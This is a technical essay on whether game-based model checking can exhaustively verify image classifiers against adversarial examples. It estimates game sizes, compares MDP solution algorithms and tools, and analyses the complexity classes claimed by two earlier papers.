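Larger moves make the tree wider and shallower but create no new grid images. With single steps, the farthest grid image in the CIFAR-10 example is 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 moves from the original, and a tree of that depth has about 10^93,105 nodes if no play ends early. If a move can change any set of dimensions, sixteen moves are enough to reach every grid image, eight to raise dimensions and eight to lower them, and the tree has about 10^14,801 nodes. Both trees contain the same images within the budget, about 10^3,780 of them. Because the size of a tree depends heavily on how the designer defines a move, the number of distinct images is a better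 measure of what an exhaustive check has to cover.

### How many moves the game needs

The depth affects the estimate most, and neither paper derives its figures of 100 and 20. Because players can undo moves, these figures make sense only as chosen limits.

The examples in the 2017 paper suggest that 100 is too low for ImageNet. Wicker and colleagues tested the image classifier VGG16 and reported either the number of changes at which their search first found a different class or the smaller number it reached later.

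| Original class | New class | Changes | Nodes in a tree of that depth (n = 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark | Tiger shark | 113 | 10^531 |
| Crutch | Bakery | 143 | 10^672 |
| Ice lolly | Nipple | 241 | 10^1132 |
| Pinwheel | Radio telescope | 287 | 10^1349 |

A tree cut off at 100 moves contains none of these four adversarial examples. Getting the network to assign an image to a particular class took even more moves. In single runs that didn't try to remove unnecessary changes, the search needed 572 pixel changes to get an image classified as "crane" and 2,553 to get one classified as "castle". A tree 2,553 moves deep has about 10^11,996 nodes.

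These numbers are upper limits on the smallest change that works. Later attacks on similar networks needed far fewer pixels. On a version of VGG16, the attack in *Sparse-RS* (2020) succeeded on almost every image by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the total. With 150 pixels it succeeded on every image, after running the network 171 times on average. So for ordinary networks, a depth of 100 is probably more than enough to include an adversarial example for nearly every image, if pixels can change by large amounts.

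Other networks are harder to fool. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks on an ImageNet model with a newer design, XCiT. With 50 changed pixels, the Sparse-RS attack failed to fool the network on 40.3% of the images, and an attack that uses the network's gradients failed on 30.5%. Both attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, but the results suggest that a depth based on one network may not suit another.

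The game needs many more moves when each dimension can change only slightly. *AutoAdversary* (2022) describes an attack that limits the change in each dimension and is designed to alter as few dimensions as possible. On ImageNet, with a limit of 8/255, it succeeded on every image but altered about 5,600 dimensions on average. With a limit of 4/255, the average rose to about 12,900. Even if one move could make the whole change in a dimension, the game would need thousands of moves to reach these altered images, and with steps of 1/255 could need several times as many. The assumed depth of 100 therefore fits a game with large moves, such as setting a pixel to black or white, but not the fine grid that the guarantees require.

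The depth of 20 for small images looks more generous. With one minute per image, Wicker and colleagues changed an average of 14.1 dimensions on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10, and an earlier attack they cite averaged 8.5 on MNIST. These are averages over 1,000 images, so some images may well need more than 20 changes.

To prove robustness, though, what matters is the size of the change that one wants to rule out. Showing that no change of up to five pixels fools the network requires a depth of five, however many pixels the best attack happens to need. For very small changes, the lists are short enough to go through:

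| Pixels changed, each to its upper or lower limit | MNIST images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 | 100,352 |
| 2 | 1.2 million | 5.0 billion |
| 3 | 640 million | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^45 | more than 10^81 |

At ten thousand images per second, checking every three-pixel change to an MNIST digit would take about 18 hours, and every four-pixel change more than nine months. For an ImageNet image, checking every two-pixel change would take about six days, and every three-pixel change over 500 years. Wicker and colleagues report two MNIST digits that the network misclassifies after a two-pixel change, and say they confirmed that these changes are optimal. If optimal means changing the fewest pixels, confirming it requires ruling out only the single-pixel changes, at most 1,568 for each digit.

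Allowing intermediate colours lowers the maximum depth that anyone can check this way. An 8-bit colour pixel can take about 16.8 million values, so changing one pixel in an ImageNet image can produce about 840 billion images, and changing 50 can produce about 10^532. This last figure counts each image only once, yet it exceeds the published estimate for a depth of 100.

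## What linear programming, value iteration and policy iteration require

In their standard form, linear programming, value iteration and policy iteration all need an explicit model and must compute a value for every state in it, though they differ in how much work they do per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists them as standard techniques for finding the best achievable probability of reaching a target in an MDP. In this section, the target is any adversarial example, and the value of an image is the probability of reaching one from it.

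### How values depend on one another

An adversarial example has value 1, because play has reached the target, and an image where play ended without reaching one has value 0. The value of any other image depends on the values of the images one move away. If chance picks the move, the value is their average, weighted by probability. If a player picks it, the value is the highest of them when the player wants an adversarial example and the lowest when the player wants to avoid one.

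For a player who wants to reach the target, the general rule is

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. This is the Bellman equation. A player who wants to avoid the target takes the minimum instead.

In the two-pixel example, (1,1) and (0,2) are adversarial, so their value is 1, and (2,0) has value 0. The other three values follow from the bottom row upwards:

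| Image | Chooser cooperates | Pixels picked at random | Chooser resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both moves from (0,1) lead to an adversarial example, so its value is 1 no matter who chooses the move. From (1,0), raising x2 leads to an adversarial example, but raising x1 does not. A chooser trying to avoid adversarial examples therefore raises x1 twice from the original input and ends at (2,0). If the chooser instead picks each move with equal probability, the value of (1,0) is 0.5, and the value of the original input is 0.75, the average of 0.5 and 1.

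This calculation needs only one pass because play never returns to an earlier image. If moves can be undone, two images can each depend on the other's value, so neither value can be calculated first. The three algorithms handle this circular dependence differently.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for each state's value, commonly 1 for target states and 0 for the rest, and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. In the random version of the two-pixel game, the first sweep raises the value of (1,0) to 0.5 and that of (0,1) to 1. The original stays at 0 because the sweep uses the old values of its two neighbours. The second sweep raises the original to 0.75, and the third changes nothing.

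A program can save sweeps by using each new value immediately. If it updates the bottom row first, a single sweep solves the example. In larger models, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) found that value iteration was two to eight times slower with the states in random order than when working backwards from the end.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound of |A|·|S|² steps for one sweep, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, because in the worst case every action could lead to every state. The image game is much sparser. Each choice of dimension and direction leads to exactly one image, so the number of steps in a sweep is proportional to the number of possible moves.

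In a game limited to h moves, value iteration is exact after h sweeps. At the depths Wicker and colleagues assumed, that would be only 20 sweeps for the small images and 100 for ImageNet images. The obstacle is the size of each sweep. Even if each pixel could change in only one direction, a single sweep over the small-image game would have to update about 3 × 10^41 images.

### Linear programming

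A linear program asks for the numbers that make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. To solve an MDP this way, one creates a variable for each state and a constraint for each combination of state and action. When the chooser cooperates, the program for the two-pixel example is:

```
minimise    v(0,0) + v(1,0) + v(0,1)

subject to  v(0,0) ≥ v(1,0)      v(0,0) ≥ v(0,1)
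            v(1,0) ≥ 0           v(1,0) ≥ 1
            v(0,1) ≥ 1           v(0,1) ≥ 1
```

The numbers 0 and 1 on the right are the known values of the bottom row. Each constraint requires a state's value to be at least what one of its moves achieves. Values that are too high would also satisfy the constraints, so the program minimises the sum. The solution is 1 for all three variables.

If the pixels are random, each state has only one constraint, with an average on the right: v(1,0) ≥ 0.5, v(0,1) ≥ 1 and v(0,0) ≥ ½v(1,0) + ½v(0,1). Minimising the sum gives 0.5, 1 and 0.75. For a resisting chooser, reversing the inequalities in the first program and maximising the sum gives 0, 1 and 0. None of these programs covers a game between two opposed players, because some states then need a maximum and others a minimum. Value iteration can handle such a game by taking the maximum or minimum at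 each state, depending on which player moves there.

Loops can make the linear program for a resisting chooser return the wrong value. Suppose a chooser can only move back and forth between two images forever. The constraints then only require the two images to have equal values, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The correct value is 0, because play never reaches an adversarial example. Minimising would give 0, but the resisting chooser's program maximises, so it would give 1. Model checkers can prevent this error by first searching the graph for states with value 0 and fixing their values.

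This preliminary search solves some versions of the image game completely. If no move is random, every state has a value of exactly 0 or 1, and a graph search finds all the values without a numerical algorithm. When both players cooperate, the search only has to determine whether any adversarial grid image is reachable. In both cases the search saves arithmetic but still has to visit the images, so it doesn't reduce the number of states.

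Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee of the three methods, since its running time is polynomial in the size of the model. However, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) reports that the solvers with a proven polynomial bound are impractical for most MDPs. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) likewise describes linear programming as slow in practice and unable to scale to larger models.

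The image game is especially awkward for this method because it has so many constraints. A tree with 1,000 choices per move and a depth of 3 has about a million images at which a player still has to choose. Each choice adds a constraint, which makes about a billion. Storing one coefficient and one index takes 12 bytes per constraint, or about 12 GB in total before the solver starts.

### Policy iteration

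A policy is a memoryless, deterministic strategy that assigns one move to each state. Policy iteration starts with any policy and alternates two steps. Evaluation computes every state's value under the current policy. Improvement uses those values to compare the moves available in each state and switches to a better one where one exists. The algorithm stops when no state has a better move.

Suppose a cooperating chooser in the two-pixel game starts with the policy "always raise x1". Evaluation gives 0 for the original, 0 for (1,0) and 1 for (0,1). At the original, raising x2 leads to (0,1), which has value 1, so the improvement step switches to raising x2. It makes the same switch at (1,0), where raising x2 leads directly to an adversarial example. The second evaluation gives 1 everywhere, so no further switch helps and the algorithm stops.

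Once the policy is fixed, only chance is left, so evaluating the policy means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The *Reinforcement Learning* survey puts each round of policy iteration at |A|·|S|² + |S|³ steps, which it says can be prohibitive. A dense table for a million equations would have 10^12 entries and take 8 TB. Programs can avoid the table if each equation involves only a few states, and in a tree they can calculate values from the bottom up. They still need a value and a chosen move for each state that requires a choice.

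Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds than value iteration (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011). It does not try every policy, which would be infeasible because a tree with 1,000 choices and a depth of only 2 has 1,000^1001, or 10^3003, policies. In the worst case, the number of rounds can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

Policy iteration is exact only if its evaluation step is exact. Hartmanns and colleagues construct an example in which the better of two moves has a value of 0.5 and the worse has 0.1. A small evaluation error can make the worse move look better, and the algorithm then stops with a value of 0.1. One can adjust the example to make this happen for any permitted error, however small.

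| Algorithm | What it stores | Work per round | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | One value per state | One update of every state | At most h in a game of h moves; possibly very many if there are loops |
| Policy iteration | One value and one move per state | Solve one equation per state, then compare all moves | Usually few; exponential in the worst case |
| Linear programming | One variable per state and one constraint per state and action | Depends on the solver | Polynomial total time with some solvers |

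### Knowing when to stop

When the number of moves is unlimited, value iteration may approach the true values but never reach them. For years, programs stopped when a sweep changed the values by less than a small threshold. But a small change can mean either that the values are nearly right or that they are improving very slowly.

Suppose each random move from a state leads to an adversarial example with probability 0.00005, ends play unsuccessfully with the same probability, and otherwise returns to the same state. The two endings are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching an adversarial example is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first sweep raises the estimate to 0.00005. If the algorithm is set to stop when a sweep changes the estimate by less than 0.0001, it stops there and returns a probability close to 0.

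This also happens with software that people rely on. Hartmanns and colleagues tested a model with two chains of 20 states each, in which a player can either move along a chain step by step, risking a fall back to the start, or gamble on a jump to the end. The lowest and highest probabilities of success are 1/3 and 2/3, but plain value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 in both of the model checkers they used. Policy iteration and linear programming also gave wrong answers on longer chains, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers. Gurobi, the fastest linear-programming solver in the comparison, was correct only for chains of up to 18 states, and policy iteration only for chains of up to 20.

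Several newer forms of value iteration repair the stopping rule by computing a lower and an upper bound.

- Interval iteration runs a second copy of the calculation that starts at 1 and works downwards. The true value always lies between the two copies, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough.
- Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary calculation first, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and applies one more update to test the guess. In the example with a true value of 0.5, a guess of 0.51 falls slightly, which confirms it as an upper bound. A guess of 0.01 rises, so the program rejects it and continues.
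- Sound value iteration, which *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced, also calculates the probability that play is still undecided after k steps. In the same example, half of the plays that have ended after one step ended at an adversarial example, and the rest face the same odds again. One sweep is therefore enough to give 0.5.

Interval iteration takes about 39,000 sweeps to determine the example's value to within 0.01. The upper and lower bounds make the answer trustworthy but do not speed up the calculation.

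The upper bound can also get stuck at 1. This happens when a player can move between two images forever, because each image takes its upper bound from the other. The solution is to merge every group of states among which a player can stay indefinitely. In the cooperative image game with reversible moves, the players can return from any grid image they have reached, as long as play has not ended. All these images would therefore merge into a single state, and the program would only have to check whether any move out of it leads to an adversarial example. However, the program has to find the images before it can merge them.

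In planning and reinforcement learning, researchers often avoid the stopping problem by discounting, which multiplies rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Each sweep then shrinks the largest error by at least that factor. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* still gives a worst-case number of sweeps proportional to 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)), and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that number about 15 times larger. Discounting would also change the question for robustness, because an adversarial example reached after 100 moves would count for less than one reached after two.

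### What a tolerance of ε saves

Wicker and colleagues say that the image game is too large even for ε-approximate methods. In value iteration, a larger ε mainly reduces the number of sweeps. In the example with the slow loop, interval iteration needs about 131,000 sweeps for an error of one in a million and 39,000 for an error of 0.01, but each sweep updates the same states in both cases.

When the players cooperate, skipping even one image can make the answer badly wrong. The value is 1 if exactly one grid image within the budget is adversarial and 0 if none is. A program that has checked every image but one and found none adversarial therefore can't guarantee an answer within 0.49 of the true value, unless it has other information about the network.

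Random moves require less work, because an unlikely image contributes little to the average. If every sequence of moves is equally likely, however, a program has to determine the outcome of at least 98% of them to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The other 2% could all lead to adversarial examples, or none could, so the average lies in a range 0.02 wide and the program can report the midpoint. For the published small-image tree, this reduces the number of sequences whose outcome must be determined from 10^60 to 0.98 × 10^60.

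The saving is substantial if a few pixels are much more likely to be picked than the rest. Suppose each of 20 moves sets a random pixel to its upper or lower limit, and each pick has a 99.9% chance of being one of the same ten pixels. The chance that all 20 moves stay within those ten pixels is 98%, so a program can ignore every other pixel and still guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The ten pixels have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of original, upper and lower values. Adding a counter for the moves gives at most 1.24 million states, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

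The random player in the 2017 game favours some pixels, since it draws them from a distribution centred on the SIFT features. But each feature covers an area of the image and an image has many features, so the distribution is unlikely to be that concentrated. Wicker and colleagues' claim about ε-approximate methods therefore holds for the games they had in mind, though not for every random game with as many images.

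### Memory and network runs

The table gives the memory needed to store the values alone, at 8 bytes per value, which is the usual precision. It shows this for one entry per sequence of moves, as in the published estimate, and for one entry per distinct image. The last column gives the time needed to classify every distinct image once, at ten thousand images per second. All figures are for the case where each pixel changes at most once and in only one direction.

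| Choices per move | Depth | Memory, by sequence | Memory, by image | Time to run the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 MB | 4 MB | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 GB | 1.3 GB | 4.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 TB | 330 GB | 48 days |
| 50,000 | 2 | 20 GB | 10 GB | 35 hours |
| 50,000 | 3 | 1 PB | 170 TB | 66 years |

Merging sequences that lead to the same image allows about one extra level of depth for small images on a machine with several hundred gigabytes of memory. For ImageNet images, a depth of 3 remains infeasible even with merging. At the assumed depth of 20, the game on small images would still need about 3 × 10^42 bytes after merging.

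The program has to run the network to classify each image and find out whether a state is a target, whereas in an ordinary model, such as one of a communication protocol, a simple test is usually enough. It needs to classify each image only once, before the first sweep, but the table shows that this can take weeks even when the values fit in memory.

A program can also use less memory by taking more time. It can evaluate a tree by following one sequence to the end, then going back to the last choice and trying the next move, keeping only the results for the current path. Four levels then need very little memory. But because the program doesn't store the images it has already classified, it classifies an image with four changed pixels up to 24 times, once for each order of the changes. With 1,000 choices per move, this increases the time from 48 days to about three years.

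Storing the moves as well as the values would take far more memory. Each stored transition needs a probability and the number of the next state, about 12 bytes in total. If play can continue from every image and each offers 1,000 moves, the transitions take 12 kB per image, and 16 GB holds about 1.3 million images. A specialised program could avoid this by generating the moves as needed, because they follow a simple rule.

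### What existing tools can hold

PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, both use value iteration by default. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as a decade old and built for performance. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), which covers a friendly competition among 19 tools, reports that most tools in the field either run a numerical algorithm on a complete model held in memory or estimate the answer from random simulations. Some combine the two approaches by exploring only part of the model. The tool mcsta can keep the model on disk, which lets it handle larger models, though their size is still limited.

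Hartmanns and colleagues compared the three algorithms on 80 problems in Storm and mcsta, with 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each problem. The basic versions gave these results:

| Method | Correct | Incorrect | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS, mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
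| Linear programming with exact fractions (SoPlex), Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

In Storm, optimistic and interval value iteration each solved 77 problems, with no incorrect results. Policy iteration with exact fractions solved 27, or up to 50 when Storm divided each model into parts and solved them in order. But the ranking depends on the problems. On 200 models from a runtime-monitoring application, where runs often return to the start, methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than linear programming and policy iteration.

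These results make value iteration a sensible first choice for a model that fits in memory. The researchers deliberately left out models that don't fit, and they didn't count the time needed to build a model. Model size and construction are the main difficulties for image games, so a better algorithm from the table would hardly help.

The memory limit restricts the size of the models such tools can solve. At 8 bytes per value, 16 GB would hold 2 billion states if the tool stored only one value for each. With ten transitions per state, at 12 bytes each, it would hold about 125 million. The largest machine in the comparison had 512 GB, enough for 64 billion states without transitions, but a tree with 1,000 choices at each node and a depth of 4 has about a trillion nodes.

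Software for games between opposed players is harder to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe tool support for advanced models, including stochastic games, as "in its infancy". Their competition tested tools on 16 such games, compared with 100 basic problems in earlier rounds. The version of the image game with an opponent therefore has as many images as the version without one, but fewer mature tools are available for it.

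### Storing images as a formula

Storm can also represent a model with binary decision diagrams, one of the compact representations that let model checkers handle more than 10^20 states in circuits and protocols. A decision diagram tests one variable at a time and branches on its value. If two branches lead to identical subdiagrams, it stores the subdiagram once. The size of the diagram therefore depends on the number of distinct subdiagrams, not on the number of states it describes.

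This representation suits the set of images within an L∞ budget well, because each dimension's range is independent of the others and the diagram needs only a few nodes per dimension. A CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows up to 10^3780 images, and a diagram for all of them would fit easily on a phone. An L1 budget takes more nodes, though still a manageable number, because the diagram must also encode how much of the total change remains.

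The hard part is describing which images are adversarial. In the two-pixel example, an image is adversarial if x1 + 2·x2 is at least 3, and each pixel can be 0, 1 or 2 if we ignore the limit on moves. The diagram needs only two branches after testing x1, because x2 must be 2 when x1 is 0, and at least 1 when x1 is either 1 or 2.

Suppose one neuron adds up 40 on-or-off pixels, each multiplied by its own weight, and compares the total with a threshold. After the diagram has tested 20 pixels, there may be 2^20 (about a million) different running totals. Two totals can share a branch only if every setting of the other 20 pixels gives the same final answer for both. If all the weights are equal, there are only 21 totals, and the diagram stays small. Trained weights are generally unequal, so far fewer totals may coincide. A network combines many such sums.

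This doesn't prove that every trained network needs a huge diagram, because a trained network's decision boundary is far from arbitrary. A few hundred thousand or a few million weights describe it completely. But a function with a short description as a network need not have a short description as a decision diagram. Model checkers succeed with circuits because engineers build circuits from repeated, loosely connected parts, and nothing in ordinary training gives a classifier that kind of structure.

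Random moves make the diagram irregular in a second way, because it then has to represent a value for each image and can share branches only where the values are equal. The two-pixel game has four values (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), but in a larger game, images at the same depth may have many slightly different probabilities of leading to an adversarial example.

Other ways to shrink a model have similar limits. Bisimulation merges states that behave identically in every possible continuation, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that computing the merged model took more time than it saved on almost all of their 80 problems. Partial-order reduction keeps only one of several equivalent orders of moves. In the image game, where the order of pixel changes rarely matters, it could remove duplicate routes between images, but every intermediate image would still need checking because it might be adversarial.

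### Finer grids in many dimensions

The algorithms above take the grid as given. A larger error tolerance can reduce the number of states if one uses it to choose a coarser grid. For the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, doubling the step from 1/255 to 2/255 cuts the upper limit on the number of images from 10^3780 to 10^2931. That is still far too many to check, and checking the coarser grid provides less information about the images between its points.

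In 1989, Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis proved that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in general. They studied discounted decision problems in which a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, an action is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and rewards and transition probabilities satisfy Lipschitz conditions. An algorithm obtains information about such a problem by evaluating the rewards and transition probabilities at chosen points. For a fixed discount factor, the number of evaluations needed in the worst case to keep the error within ε grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(2n+m), so halving ε multiplies that number by 2^(2n+m). The exponent counts the numbers needed to specify one transition: n for the current state, m for the action and n for the next state.

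The bound doesn't carry over directly to the image game, because the moves are known in advance and only the network's scores, which depend on n numbers, have to be looked up. A simpler argument covers this case. Suppose a score with an L∞ Lipschitz constant of 10 is zero everywhere except, possibly, for one narrow peak. A peak 0.2 high can fit in a cell 0.04 wide, and the cube contains 25^n such cells, 25 along each dimension. An algorithm that leaves a cell unchecked could miss the peak, so it can't guarantee the maximum score with an error below 0.1. That guarantee requires checking 15,625 cells in three dimensions and about 10^1096 for an MNIST image, which has 784 dimensions.

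If the budget is small enough that the region of interest is narrower than one of these cells, the argument requires only one run of the network, which matches the Lipschitz test for one image. Once the budget is too large for a single test, the number of runs grows exponentially with the dimension n. A region two cells wide in every dimension already requires 2^n runs.

Both arguments concern the worst case over all functions that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, for algorithms that can only evaluate the function at individual points. A verifier that reads the network's weights has more information and can, for instance, rule out a peak in a whole region without visiting each cell. These bounds therefore don't apply to methods that analyze neurons instead of images.

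## Complexity measured by the size of the game

Wicker et al. and Wu et al. classify the problem as solvable in time polynomial in the size of the fully constructed game, which is far too large to write down. A verifier starts with only a network and an image. Relative to the size of that input, the problem's complexity class depends on how player II behaves.

### Complexity classes and the length of the input

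A complexity class groups yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. An amount is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.
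- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that a program can answer in exponential time, such as 2^n or 2^(n²) steps.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, but not which of these containments are strict. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Membership in a class therefore puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and hardness for the class puts a lower limit on it.

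The complexity class depends on how the input is written. To test whether a number N is prime, a program can try dividing it by every smaller number, which takes about N steps. This running time is polynomial if the input consists of N tally marks, but exponential if N is written in ordinary digits, because each additional digit multiplies the work by ten.

Similarly, in the image game, an algorithm that handles each grid image once takes linear time if its input is the list of images, and exponential time if its input is the network and the original image. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 10^3780 grid images. The CIFAR-10 network that Wicker and colleagues tested has only 1,250,858 parameters, or about 5 MB at four bytes each, and the original image takes 3 kB.

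### When the input is the whole game

If player II cooperates, a graph search for an adversarial image visits each state and follows each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the game. The search is almost trivial when the game is given explicitly, because both papers define the game so that every state includes the class the network gives its image. A program can read through the list of states, look for the target class and note the smallest distance. This running time excludes most of the computation, which is running the network on every image beforehand.

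If player II is an opponent and nothing is random, a program can work backwards from the adversarial images to find every state from which player I can force the game to reach one. It starts with the set of adversarial images. It adds a state where player I moves once at least one move from that state leads into the set, and a state where player II moves once all moves from that state do.

In the two-pixel example with a resisting chooser, the set starts with (1,1) and (0,2) and gains only (0,1), because (1,0) and the original each have a move that leads outside the set. Loops cause no difficulty, because player II can avoid adversarial images forever from any state that never joins the set. The program takes distance into account by adding the adversarial images in order, nearest first. *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games* (2014) reports that games without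 randomness can be solved in almost linear time.

If player II moves at random, the game is an MDP, which linear programming solves in polynomial time if the input gives each probability as a fraction of reasonable length. The random player in the 2017 game draws pixels from Gaussian distributions, whose probabilities generally can't be written exactly as fractions, so a program has to round them first.

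Rewards cause a similar problem under L2, where distances are square roots and the average reward is a weighted sum of them. No known method can always decide in polynomial time whether such a sum exceeds a given number. Accepting a tiny rounding error avoids the problem, as does asking for the probability of reaching the target class instead of the average reward.

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) gives a general result for games on graphs in which each state belongs to a maximising player, a minimising player or chance. If a game has only two of these three types of state, a program can find the values and optimal strategies in polynomial time. Every version of the image game in the two papers meets this condition, so their claim that the problem is in P is correct.

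If the number of moves is limited, the complexity also depends on how the limit is written. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) studied how hard it is to decide whether a given first move is optimal in an explicit MDP that stops after H moves. The problem is in P if H is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. They proved that it is EXPTIME-complete if H can be any number written in binary, where 30 digits are enough for a limit of a billion moves. This makes no difference to the explicit image game, because even 24,576 moves, enough to reach the farthest grid image in the CIFAR-10 example, is far fewer than the 10^3780 images.

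### Why memoryless strategies are not a sufficient reason

Both papers present the P result as a by-product of their theorem that deterministic, memoryless strategies suffice for player I. The result is true, but it doesn't follow from that theorem, which leaves a finite number of strategy tables that can still be exponential in the number of states. A player with 100 states and two moves in each has 2^100 tables, or about 10^30.

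The inference fails for simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon introduced. In these games, two opposed players and chance each control some of the states, and one player tries to reach a target. Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless, yet nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for solving the games. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026) still calls the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem.

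Memoryless strategies provide a short certificate. To prove that player I can reach the target with probability at least ½, one writes down player I's table of moves. Fixing those moves leaves an MDP in which only player II and chance act, so the checker can compute player II's best reply in polynomial time. The certificate is valid if player I still reaches the target with probability at least ½ against that reply. A table for player II can similarly prove that the answer is no.

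The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, as Condon proved. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) uses a variant of this argument for a broader family of games. It guesses a table for each player, computes the resulting values and checks that they satisfy the Bellman equations.

The problem is in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not among the hardest in NP. If it were NP-complete, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games* (Dieckelmann, 2007) reports that considerable efforts to prove the problem hard for a specific class had failed.

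The fastest general method Zwick knows of starts with any strategy for one player. It deletes a random move that the strategy doesn't use and solves the smaller game. If restoring the deleted move brings no improvement, the solution also holds for the full game. Otherwise the method switches to that move and continues from the improved strategy. For a player with n states and two moves in each, the expected number of steps is at most e^(2√n). With 100 states, this bound is about 490 million, far below the 10^30 possible strategies, but it grows faster than any polynomial.

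A game can also be in P when memoryless strategies don't suffice. If the number of moves is limited, a player may need a counter, but working backwards from the last move still takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the number of moves.

The P claim holds because neither paper combines two opposed players with chance, and a small change to the rules could undo it. A researcher might, for example, model camera noise by letting chance alter a random pixel after each of an opponent's moves. If changes are reversible, the game combines opposition, chance and loops, as Condon's does, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time, even with the whole game in memory. If neither the players nor chance can reverse a change, every play ends, and working backwards solves the game in polynomial time.

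### When the input is the network and the image

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, distinguishes planning problems that list every state from those that describe each state by the values of separate variables. The second kind of description can be exponentially shorter. The network and the original image together form such a description, with the input dimensions as the variables.

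For this input, Wu and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives a running time that is exponential in n. This is an upper limit for a method that builds the whole game, and other methods may be much faster. A huge number of states does not by itself make a problem EXPTIME-hard. Suppose the classifier is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum of the dimensions with a threshold. To raise the sum as far as an L∞ budget allows, one increases every dimension with a positive weight and decreases every dimension with a negative one. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,072 simple decisions, although there are up to 10^3780 grid images.

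A network with many neurons offers no such shortcut in general, but the cooperative question is still in NP. The certificate is the adversarial image, which takes only 3 kB for CIFAR-10. A checker confirms that the image differs from the original by whole steps, measures the distance and runs the network once. Neither game paper makes this argument, though it follows from the definition of NP. The argument assumes that one run of the network takes polynomial time, which holds for ordinary layers with weights of finite precision. The checker can skip softmax, because softmax never changes which class has the highest score.

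A network is robust on the grid if no adversarial image exists there, so deciding robustness is in coNP. One such image disproves robustness, but a proof of robustness may not be comparably short. For common types of network, deciding whether an adversarial image exists is NP-complete, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely.

Finding the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image takes only a few more questions of the same kind. In the CIFAR-10 example, an L1 distance is a whole number of steps between 1 and 24,576. A program can test whether an adversarial grid image exists within half the maximum distance, then halve the remaining range after each answer. Fifteen answers are enough to find the exact distance or establish that no adversarial grid image exists.

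Not every search through exponentially many states has such a short certificate. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* cites a proof by Tom Bylander that planning is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a definite outcome. The shortest plan may pass through exponentially many states, so it can be too long to serve as a certificate. In the image game, the players can move each dimension directly to its final value, and the checker doesn't need to see the moves. If they reach an adversarial image on the way, play ends early, but that image is no farther from the original than the final one would have been.

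### Opponents and chance

When player I has an opponent, a single adversarial image proves little, because player II can avoid it. The natural certificate is player I's whole strategy, which needs a move for every image player II could produce and may be exponentially long. The same is true when player II moves at random, so the NP argument doesn't cover either case.

If the number of moves is at most polynomial in the input's length, however, a program needs little memory, because it can evaluate the tree one sequence of moves at a time. At each level it stores only the current move and the best value so far, or a running average if the move is random. For 20 rounds on a small image, this takes a few hundred bytes beyond the memory needed to run the network, even if the tree has 10^60 nodes. The search would never finish in practice, but PSPACE limits only memory, so both versions belong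 to it, as does a version with both an opponent and chance.

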